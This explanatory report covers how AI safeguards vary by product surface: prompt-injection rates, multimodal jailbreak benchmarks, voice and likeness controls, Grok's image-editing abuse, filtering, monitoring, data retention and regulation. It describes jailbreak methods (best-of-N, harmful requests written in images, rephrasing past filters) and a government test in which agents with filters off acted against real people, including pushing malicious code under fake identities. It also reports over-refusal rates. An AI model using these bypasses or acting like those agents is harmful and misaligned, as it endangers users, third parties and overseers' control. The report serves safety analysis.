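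Trained refusals help less against instructions in a stranger's email because the requested action may look ordinary. Users do sometimes ask an assistant to forward a bank statement, for example. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as parts of the same stream of text, so to resist the attack it has to keep track of who has the authority to give instructions.

The risk also depends on the product. Anthropic says browser agents are particularly exposed because any web page, advertisement or embedded document could contain an attack, and because the agent can do many things useful to an attacker, such as filling in forms and downloading files. A coding agent confined to a single project usually reads less material from strangers. Anthropic now tests coding, computer use and browser use separately.

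The clearest published comparison of a single model across surfaces is for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. VentureBeat summarised the results from the model's system card. "Screen control" here means an agent operating a computer through its graphical interface.

| Surface | Attempts by the attacker | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | No | 0% |
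| Screen control | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Screen control | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Screen control | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

Without extra safeguards, the same model resisted every attack as a coding agent but failed most of the time when controlling a screen. A company that tested only its coding agent would have missed the problem. The extra safeguards lowered the attack success rate for screen control by about 21 points, but an attacker who could try 200 times would still usually have succeeded.

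Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed, but by less than if each attempt were independent. With an independent 17.8% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.822¹⁰, or about 86%. The actual rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts. This suggests that Opus 4.6 was reliably vulnerable to some attacks and resistant to others, so the average success rate for single attempts can hide situations in which an attack nearly always works.

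More recent results are much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Because the tests differ, the two rates do not show that Opus 5 is safer in a browser than elsewhere. The browser result is also for Anthropic's own software, so another company's browser agent might not match it even with the same model.

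Even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks (a common rule of thumb divides three by the number of trials). Real attackers also adapt to defences, so a fixed set of scenarios may understate the risk. In earlier browser tests, Anthropic tried to account for this by using an automated attacker that combines many known techniques.

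TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacked directly through chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, so better training seems to help agents as well as chatbots. However, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

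Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can reach many people at once. If 100,000 browser agents read a malicious advertisement that works 1% of the time, it would compromise 1,000 of them. The damage would depend on what those agents were allowed to do. Li and Zhao recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, a principle known as least privilege, and enforcing those limits outside the model. An agent comparing hotel prices, for example, does not need to read its user's email, and without that access a successful injection could not make it forward any.

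## When a model gains images, speech or video

Trained refusals often weaken when a model gains tools, even if the request is still plain text. A new modality (a kind of input or output, such as images or speech) changes the form of the request or the reply. If a company adds voice to a chatbot, a user may speak the same words the model has learned to refuse in writing. Whether the model still refuses depends partly on how it processes sound, and some of the new dangers don't come from the words.

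### How protections built for text can fail

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers. When a user adds a photograph or recording, a component called an encoder converts it into similar lists, which the model processes together with the text. Much refusal training uses only text, so the model learns to associate refusal with the patterns that harmful sentences produce. A picture with the same harmful content can produce a different pattern, which may not trigger a refusal.

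Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for this difference inside ten open models that accept text and images. They searched for neurons, single numerical features within the network, that cause a model to refuse. For text, they found 48 to 130 per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Resetting these neurons to their average values for harmless requests cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. For images, they found at most nine per model, and resetting those had no consistent effect. The models did refuse some harmful pictures, but the mechanism behind those refusals was spread across many neurons.

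The design of the encoder also matters. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) compares two speech models after further training on harmless questions and attributes their different results to how closely each encoder matches speech to text. AF3 places speech far from the boundary between text the model refuses and text it accepts, and training on recordings usually made it easier to jailbreak. Qwen2.5-Omni keeps speech and text closer together, and training on written questions did more damage on average than training on recordings.

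Image generators have the reverse problem, because the request is text but the harm is in the picture. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained several image models to refuse to draw feet, as a stand-in for unsafe content. The models usually refused when a prompt contained the word "feet". When the prompt used the rare expression "secondary balance units" instead, only one model ever refused, which suggests the training had taught them to avoid the word more than the drawing of feet.

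A harmless picture and a harmless sentence can also be dangerous together. For example, a user might photograph bottles of bleach and ammonia and ask how much of each to mix for a stronger cleaner. The mixture releases toxic gas, but a filter that checked the picture and the question separately could pass both.

Text filters have a further weakness with speech because they need a transcript, which leaves out the speaker's tone, music and background sounds. The transcript may also be wrong where accuracy matters most. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that two versions of the speech recogniser Whisper made noticeably more errors on unsafe dialogue about self-harm than on most other unsafe dialogue.

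Filters that work directly on sound and pictures are fairly new. In December 2025, *OmniGuard* described audio filters as "largely unexplored". For *Omni-UBench* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues assembled more than 183,000 samples of text, images, audio, video and combinations of them to compare such filters.

Some harms have no real equivalent in text. A chatbot can imitate someone's writing style, but a voice model might be able to impersonate that person on a call to their bank, and a video model can show them doing something they never did. The script may be harmless, in which case a text filter has nothing to detect.

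### The same request in different forms

Earlier studies had shown that people could get around a model's refusals by writing a harmful request inside a picture. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested the problem more systematically. The study converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, using text, images, video, speech and combinations of these, and gave them to 11 models. A model that can't make out a picture may look safe only because it doesn't know what the user wants, so the study counted only the requests that each model could understand.

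One small open model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, was examined in more detail because its protections were weak. The table shows how often it refused before and after two kinds of extra safety training.

| Form of the request | Original model | After text-only training | After training on images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 67% | 77% | 77% |
| Words in an image, with text | 28% | 39% | 72% |
| Speech, with text | 39% | 53% | 67% |
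| Words in an image, speech and text | 18% | 36% | 60% |

Text-only training partly carried over to speech and images. It reduced the share of harmful replies from 50% to 27% for spoken requests and from 62% to 40% for requests written in an image. After the same training, only 6% of replies to typed requests were harmful. Training on images and text also helped with speech, even though neither dataset contained any, so a company may not need separate training for every combination of modalities.

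Larger commercial models did better, though not uniformly. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful replies to 7% of requests in a single modality and 11% of those that combined text and speech with an image or video. The figures for the newer Gemini 3 Pro were 7% and 28%. A company that tested only single modalities would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

Li and colleagues also compared text with pictures, using 472 harmful requests. In one version, the user typed the request. In the others, the user provided a picture that either showed the activity or contained the request in writing, and asked for detailed steps to carry out the activity.

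GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 79% of the typed requests, 62% of those written in a picture and only 10% of those shown as a scene. Gemma-4-31B was far more consistent, refusing 95%, nearly 100% and 89% respectively. All ten models refused more often when requests were written in a picture than when they were shown as a scene, which suggests that the models relied heavily on reading the words. Some of the difference may come from scenes that left the user's intention unclear, since Li and colleagues, unlike Pan's team, did not exclude misunderstood pictures.

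A new modality does not always make a model less safe. Adding a harmful picture to an already harmful typed request usually made little difference, though it lowered refusals from 91% to 77% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and raised them from 86% to 96% in Qwen3-VL-2B.

### Speech and what the words leave out

Refusals carry over better to speech in some recent models. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six speech models, two of them also in a reasoning mode, in English and Chinese. Without jailbreaks, the open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of the 8,708 openly harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of the requests in written English and 92.1% in clear speech.

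Older models had a larger gap between how often they refused typed and spoken requests. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports that Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 1% of typed harmful requests and 7% of the same requests spoken in a neutral voice. Typhoon-audio's failure rate rose from 56% to 84%.

Other protections can weaken even when refusals carry over well. *VoxSafeBench* also includes requests to repeat, format or save secrets such as account numbers. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed the secret in 24% of typed requests and 78% of those in clear speech. Gemini 3 Flash also disclosed more secrets in speech, but the open models all disclosed slightly fewer. These results are more mixed than Wang and colleagues suggest when they present the problem as a general weakness of speech. The test is strict, because a user may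 have a good reason to ask an assistant to read back their own account number.

The most serious failures came from requests whose words were harmless. In one test, a child's voice asked questions such as how to use a power drill. GPT-4o-Audio answered every request directly and showed no sign of considering the speaker's age. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the child and either added a warning or declined in 39.5% of cases. When the researchers instead gave text models the written note "The speaker is a child", the safest model responded appropriately 92.5% of the time.

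The leading speech models could usually identify cues in the speaker's voice and surroundings when asked directly, but they often failed to use them when answering an ordinary question. Unclear recordings do not explain the failures, because human listeners recognised the child's voice in 98.5% of the clips they checked. The researchers had also told the speech models that these cues might matter.

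This suggests a fairly simple safeguard, in which a separate program could detect a child's voice and pass that information to the model as text. The program would sometimes mistake an adult for a child, and *VoxSafeBench* does not measure how much inconvenience that would cause. A toymaker would not need the detector, since it could put the user's likely age in the model's standing instructions.

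### From preset voices to custom voices

OpenAI's 2024 launch of GPT-4o's voice mode is an early example of a company adapting its safeguards to speech. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI converted its existing text safety tests into synthetic speech. The model avoided unsafe replies in 95% of the text tests and 93% of the speech tests. OpenAI also ran its existing text filter on transcripts of both sides of the conversation.

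Neither measure could stop the model from imitating a person's voice. During testing, GPT-4o had occasionally spoken in the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained it to use only preset voices made with actors, and added a classifier that checked the audio as the model spoke. If the voice did not match the chosen preset, the system cut off the reply. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

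This safeguard blocked every voice that was not on a short list, so it did not have to identify whose voice the model was imitating. OpenAI was less certain about other protections. Testers saw signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model less safe, an effect that clean synthetic recordings would not reveal.

OpenAI's current GPT-Live models still use preset voices in ChatGPT. OpenAI now tests its voice models on real recordings from users who have agreed to share them. It also checks conversations as they happen and can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. Since the end of July 2026, supported audio from ChatGPT and the API has carried a hidden watermark, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

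Developers have more freedom over voices than ChatGPT users do. OpenAI lets any API customer create a voice from a written description. Only eligible customers can create one from a recording, and they must also upload a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement.

OpenAI prohibits customers from naming a person to imitate in a description. But a customer could describe a celebrity's accent, pitch and pace without giving a name, and OpenAI would not require a consent recording. It is unclear how closely the voice could resemble the celebrity's. The preset list protected people in the app, but it does not provide the same protection in the API.

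### Sora's rules on real people

Users of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, wanted to create many different people, so limiting it to a short list of approved faces would have made it much less useful. The system instead had to distinguish invented people from real people who had not consented.

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, it blocked videos of real people unless those people had opted in through a feature called "cameo". According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), people had to follow a series of instructions to prove who they were, and could then let friends use their likeness. Users could not upload photographs of people to turn into videos. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) adds that the company checked prompts, video frames and audio transcripts, and did not support generating videos of public figures from text.

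Within weeks, some users had nevertheless generated the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston. A joint statement from OpenAI, Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies acknowledged that OpenAI had required opt-in consent from the start (reposted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections*, 2025). The rule covered Cranston, but the filters failed to enforce it. OpenAI expressed regret, strengthened the filters and promised to respond quickly to complaints.

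Videos of Martin Luther King Jr. exposed a gap in the rule, which required living people to opt in before users could depict them. *Forgiveness Before Permission* notes that OpenAI allowed users to depict public figures who had died, and King could not opt in or out. After his estate complained about disrespectful videos, OpenAI blocked his likeness. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI also let the representatives of other dead public figures opt out on their behalf.

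OpenAI later relaxed one of its launch restrictions. By March 2026, users could make videos from photographs of family and friends if they declared that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes stricter content limits for these videos than for cameos, which OpenAI had renamed "characters". The stricter limits made sense because the evidence of consent was weaker when the person in the photograph no longer had to prove anything. OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April, so there was little time to see how well these rules worked.

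### What the new filters block by mistake

Filters for a new modality also block some legitimate uses. OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters on thousands of prompts from people who had tried to get around them, and measured how often the filters missed prohibited content and how often they blocked legitimate content.

| Type of content | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
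| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

Even a low rate of wrongly blocked videos can affect many people when most requests are harmless. Suppose users request 10,000 videos that touch on self-harm, 100 of them unsafe. At the rates in the table, the filters would block nearly all of the unsafe videos but also about 535 harmless ones, perhaps including some made for suicide prevention. The number of harmless videos blocked would probably be lower in practice, because OpenAI's test prompts were unusually difficult. The results also do not measure how often the filters missed an ordinary video of a real person who had not consented, as happened with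 Cranston.

GPT-4o was about as willing to answer harmless requests in speech as in text: it did not refuse them in 82% of speech tests and 81% of text tests. But about 4% of the English conversations that the new voice classifier flagged, and 5% of those in other languages, contained no unauthorised voice. OpenAI acknowledged that it was disconnecting more conversations than necessary when people spoke languages other than English.

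A harmful picture can also make a model refuse a harmless question that has nothing to do with it. When Li and colleagues paired such pictures with unrelated, harmless questions, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 42% of the questions, compared with 6% without a picture. Such refusals could be a serious nuisance for journalists and content moderators who have to work with violent images.

However, models that refused more harmless questions were not always safer. Qwen3.5-9B refused 17.5% of the harmless questions and 93% of requests for instructions to carry out a harmful activity shown in a picture. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more of the harmless questions but only 56% of the harmful requests.

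## Filters and monitoring that belong to one surface

Filters, age checks and account monitoring run outside the model, unlike trained refusals. A product has them only if someone has connected them to it, so the same model can be well protected in one app and poorly protected in another.

### The path of a request

When someone types a question into a company's own chat app, the company can first check the account. It may know or estimate the user's age, for example. According to its *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, OpenAI uses age prediction to give teenagers a different version of its service, with extra protection against harmful topics. A rate limit caps how many requests the account can send in a given period.

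Next, an input classifier checks the question. If the question passes, the app adds its standing instructions and sends everything to the model, and an output classifier checks the reply. Monitoring software may later search the account's stored requests for patterns of misuse. If Anthropic suspects a violation of its usage policy, it may warn the user, slow down the account or close it. A blocked request does not by itself count as a violation.

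A filter can redirect a question to another model instead of ending the conversation. Anthropic can send flagged questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry from Claude Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

When another company builds an app on the model, the model company's rate limit applies to the app maker's whole account, so one abusive user may be hard to find among thousands of ordinary ones. The model company can still run its own classifiers, because every request passes through its servers. If the app maker buys the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, the provider may store the requests and do the monitoring instead.

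Monitoring can catch some attacks that filters miss. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attacker makes 300, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, assuming the attempts are independent. The real chance is probably lower, because similar prompts tend to fail together. The attack would also leave nearly 300 blocked requests on the account, which monitoring software could easily spot.

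### The same model in an app, an API and a cloud service

Many businesses do not want an AI company to store what they send it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes an arrangement called zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not keep prompts or replies after the API returns an answer. Filters can still check each request as it passes, but nobody can later compare the text of many requests.

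In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* lists six of them, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic requires 30 days of storage for these models on every surface where it offers them, and writes that "these policies follow the model". The table shows how this works for Fable 5.2 on three surfaces. Bedrock is the AWS service that sells access to models from several companies.

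| | Claude app (consumer plans) | Claude API | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time filters | Always on | Always on | Always on |
| Optional filters | None for the user to add | Developer can add its own | Customer can add its own |
| Who stores and monitors requests | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
| Who may read flagged requests | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Approved Anthropic reviewers | AWS reviewers |
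| If a customer allows no storage | Not an option | Model unavailable without an exemption | AWS blocks the request unless the customer has an exemption |

The same rule applies on all three surfaces, but the company that does the monitoring varies, and on Bedrock it changed within a few months. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system in which AWS stored no prompts or outputs and used classifier scores to look for recurring misuse. To use Fable 5, which arrived in June, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that this data had stayed with AWS for every earlier model on Bedrock.

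According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now stores Fable requests itself for up to 30 days, its own staff may review them, and it does not share them with Anthropic. This is better for customers' privacy but worse for safety. Anthropic argues for storing data on the grounds that serious misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts. If an attacker sends half of their requests through Anthropic's API and half through Bedrock, neither company has the full record. The companies could still exchange summaries or warnings about particular accounts, and the April rules allowed AWS to share anonymised scores with model developers.

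Monitoring also depends on the model. On Bedrock, AWS stores nothing from Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. For most OpenAI models there, AWS keeps only the requests that a classifier has flagged, and analyses them automatically. That would help with best-of-N jailbreaking, in which many attempts set off the filter. It would help much less with a long campaign of requests that each look innocent, because the classifier would flag nothing for AWS to keep.

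Microsoft gives its cloud customers more control over filters. By default, it filters hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and prompt injection for models on its Foundry platform, except audio models such as Whisper. Customers can adjust the filters for each deployment, so a company could run the same model in two deployments with different protections. However, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* directs customers who want modified filters to an application form.

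Microsoft runs abuse monitoring separately from the filters. Software classifies the content and assesses how frequent and severe a customer's harmful requests are. Authorised Microsoft employees may then examine the flagged material. Customers can also apply to have this monitoring modified. Microsoft warns that without human review, its detection of abuse "may be less accurate".

Anthropic is trying to keep monitoring customers' requests without holding the data itself. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that Anthropic worked on with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. The customer can store its requests in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's software searches them for signs of serious misuse. Any warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that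 OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

This should work well against stolen passwords and rogue employees, because the customer wants to stop both. It would be weaker if the customer's managers were behind the misuse, since they would receive the warning. Limiting the system to approved customers reduces that risk.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no storage. AWS says this exemption will last on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. Anthropic's real-time filters still apply to these customers, but nobody can search their past requests for patterns.

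### Grok's image editing

In January 2026, xAI restricted its image tool on one surface, but people could still use it on others. People can reach Grok, xAI's chatbot, in at least four ways: by mentioning its account in a public post on the social network X, using it privately inside X, opening the standalone Grok app or visiting the Grok website.

Around the start of 2026, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to remove their clothing or put them in bikinis. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh of the images that the Grok account posted on X over 24 hours. Oh estimated that the account posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

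Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported millions of sexualised images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children. Oh's hourly rate would give about 1.8 million over the same period, which is roughly consistent. Oh's analysis covered only what the Grok account posted publicly. Outsiders could not count images made privately in the app or on the website this way.

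The table shows what xAI and X restricted on each surface and what reporters found afterwards.

| Date | Grok account's replies on X | Grok inside X | Standalone app | Grok website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9 January | Free, with daily limits | Free, with daily limits | Free | Not reported |
| 9 January: first restriction | Paying subscribers only | Free users could still edit images | Still free | Not reported |
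| About 15 January: second restriction | No edits that put real people in revealing clothing; other image features for subscribers only | Such images of real people blocked in countries where they are illegal | No change reported | No change reported |
| Mid-January: The Verge's test in the UK | Not reported separately | Could still undress women in photographs, on a free account | Unclear | Unclear |
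| Some weeks later: The Verge's test with a male reporter | Not reported | Undressed him, free | Undressed him, free | Undressed him, free and without an account |

The first restriction was mainly a paywall. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) confirmed on 9 January that people could still make images in the standalone app without subscribing. On X, free users could no longer get images by replying to the Grok account, but they could edit images on the desktop site or by pressing and holding one in the X app, according to TechSpot (2026).

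A paywall offers some protection because a company can identify paying customers more easily and fewer people can use the tool. But Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that the change did not meaningfully limit the model itself. The British government objected that the change turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

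The second restriction was closer to a real filter, because it prohibited a type of image for everyone, including subscribers. X also promised to block such images inside the Grok tab, but only in countries where they were illegal. The Verge found that free users in the UK, one of those countries, could still get around the block, often just by rephrasing the request.

xAI's public statements did little to explain the gaps. It answered Nolan's questions with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". Elon Musk, who owns the company, said shortly before the second restriction that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "Literally zero". This does not directly contradict the figure of 23,000, which counts sexualised images and not only naked ones, but it leaves most of the complaint unanswered.

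The most recent of these reports, Engadget's account of the later test, concluded that Grok may have stopped undressing women without their consent but would still do it to men. The reporter used photographs of himself and found that Grok rarely resisted, though it sometimes blurred the result. A few attempts by one journalist can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. Because the test involved a man, it also can't show whether xAI had fixed the problem for women on all the surfaces.

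The pattern suggests that xAI attached at least some of its restrictions to particular routes to the image tool rather than to the tool itself, with the strictest rules on the most public route. That would have reduced the number of abusive images in people's replies on X, which were a large part of the harm, but someone who wanted to make one privately only had to open a different app.

### Looser filters for verified users

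Anthropic loosens some filters for people whose work those filters obstruct. A filter for cyberattacks often can't tell an attacker from a defender, because both may need to analyse malicious software or test whether a weakness is real. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) therefore offers security professionals three levels of access after checking who they are and what they do.

The lowest level, Defense Access, covers work such as investigating attacks and analysing malware, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access is for organisations that look for weaknesses in systems by attacking them with the owner's permission, and allows up to 75 people by default. Specialized Access allows up to 25 people and covers critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level,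 including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

Anthropic also considers where an organisation operates and whom it works for. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or use them for something else.

Anthropic does not extend these exceptions automatically. Approval for one organisation does not cover another organisation under the same owner. An API customer has to switch on the looser filters for a particular workspace, which cannot be the default workspace. A security firm that wants to use the looser filters for its clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which the firm's customers can write their own prompts to the model. On Team plans, however, every user in the organisation gets the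 looser filters.

The programme changes only the cybersecurity filters, so the ordinary biology filters still apply to a verified security researcher. Anthropic's usage policy mentions a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists.

In July 2026, Anthropic did not offer the cyber programme through Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. It now offers the programme through both. Customers on Google's platform have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic, while on Bedrock the programme is open only to organisations that have an exemption from data retention.

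The programme normally requires human review of flagged requests. Anthropic says Bedrock doesn't yet support this, so on Bedrock it admits only organisations that don't need the review. The odd result is that the Bedrock customers with looser cyber filters are the ones whose requests nobody stores. That could be reasonable if Anthropic checked them thoroughly before granting both exceptions. Anthropic's claim about Bedrock is hard to reconcile with AWS's statement that its staff may review flagged Fable requests, unless Anthropic means a different kind of review.

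### A test with the safeguards off

Safety testers also need models with fewer filters than the public gets, because a filter can hide what a model can do. Anthropic has given government testers a range of versions, from unprotected models to ones with full safeguards. Testers can develop an attack on an unprotected version and see whether it still works as Anthropic adds protections.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an exercise in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software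 project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in about nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures are not estimates of how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because the challenge was hard and, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

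The test shows the danger of removing one protection without adding another, though it does not show whether the missing filters would have stopped the agents. AISI had good reasons for allowing internet access and turning off the filters, and it had isolated the agents from its own systems. But it had no real-time monitoring designed for the exercise. Its general security software detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

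Anthropic had reported earlier incidents in which its models reached real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Those models also ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic includes in its released products, as is standard for such tests. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents had different causes but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

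A test environment is also a surface. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when testing earlier models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.

### Copies that leave the surface

Filters and monitoring work only on requests that pass through a company's servers, so they do not cover copies of the model run elsewhere. They can also stop working when a customer changes the model.

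Fine-tuning by a customer is the least drastic of these changes, because the altered model usually stays on the provider's servers. The training may weaken the model's refusals even if the customer means no harm, as happened with the speech models trained on harmless questions, but the provider can still filter inputs and outputs. In April 2026, AWS said it might run its classifiers on models that customers had fine-tuned on Bedrock. It also ran automated tests on these models and could fail a fine-tuning job if the model's responses broke the original developer's terms. Testing at that point is useful because the developer never tested the fine-tuned version.

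Downloadable weights have no such checkpoint. Even on Bedrock, AWS excludes OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models from its rule on storing flagged requests. The exclusion makes some sense, since someone who wanted to misuse a gpt-oss model could run it on another computer.

One way to make downloadable models safer is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and doesn't have to be taught to refuse questions about it. In October 2026, AISI reported tests of this method on open biological models that work with proteins. It found that filtering reduced the dangerous abilities without doing much damage to the others, but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". These models are specialist scientific tools, not chatbots, so the result is only weak evidence of how well trained refusals survive. It does suggest that even a protection built into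 what a model knows may not last once other people can train it.

Downloadable models are getting closer to the best closed ones. In 2026, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Attackers blocked by a company's filters may therefore wait less than a year for a downloadable model that offers a similar ability without those filters.

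A model's abilities can also spread without its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model can learn to solve the same problems, but it gets none of the filters or monitoring that surrounded the original. It may not learn the original's refusals either, especially if the developer leaves them out of the training data. In its November 2026 policy, OpenAI gives this as a reason for restricting distillation, warning that training on its outputs can transfer capabilities "without carrying those safeguards over".

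OpenAI's customers may not copy its models' answers to train a model meant to compete with OpenAI's, or use its models to write that model's training tasks, grade its work or select its training data. The ban applies even if a different company does the training. OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 of training on outputs from OpenAI's models and told the Financial Times that it had some evidence, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI’s content*.

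The safety argument is sound, but it does not fully explain why OpenAI bans only competing models, since a model can be dangerous without competing with ChatGPT and a competitor can add good safeguards of its own. The ban also protects OpenAI's business. Anthropic's rule is broader and prohibits anyone from training any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission. Both companies have to detect the copying as it happens, for example from unusual patterns in an account's requests, because they cannot apply their filters to the new model afterwards.

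## Laws that attach duties to the model

A company's filters cover only the traffic that passes through them. Some laws instead place duties on the company that trained a model, whichever products use it. The most important are the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's.

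A law that attaches duties to a model has to specify which models it covers, which later versions count as new, what counts as a release, and who is responsible after another company modifies the model. The EU and California rules are quite different on these points, so a new product can create duties in one place and none in the other.

### Which models the laws cover

Both laws identify models mainly by the computing power used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn written prompts into images or video. Its provider must document the model, give other companies the information they need to build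 on it, and have a copyright policy.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which include threats to safety and fundamental rights, and loss of control over the model. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

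The European Commission describes two ways to estimate the number of operations, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. A common rule of thumb for the second is six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well below California's.

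The Act regulates products separately, as AI systems. If a start-up builds a tutoring app on Claude, Anthropic keeps the duties for the model and the start-up takes on the duties for the system. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model company can avoid the model duties only by explicitly excluding the EU market.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer must count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the later training brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and makes the model a frontier model.

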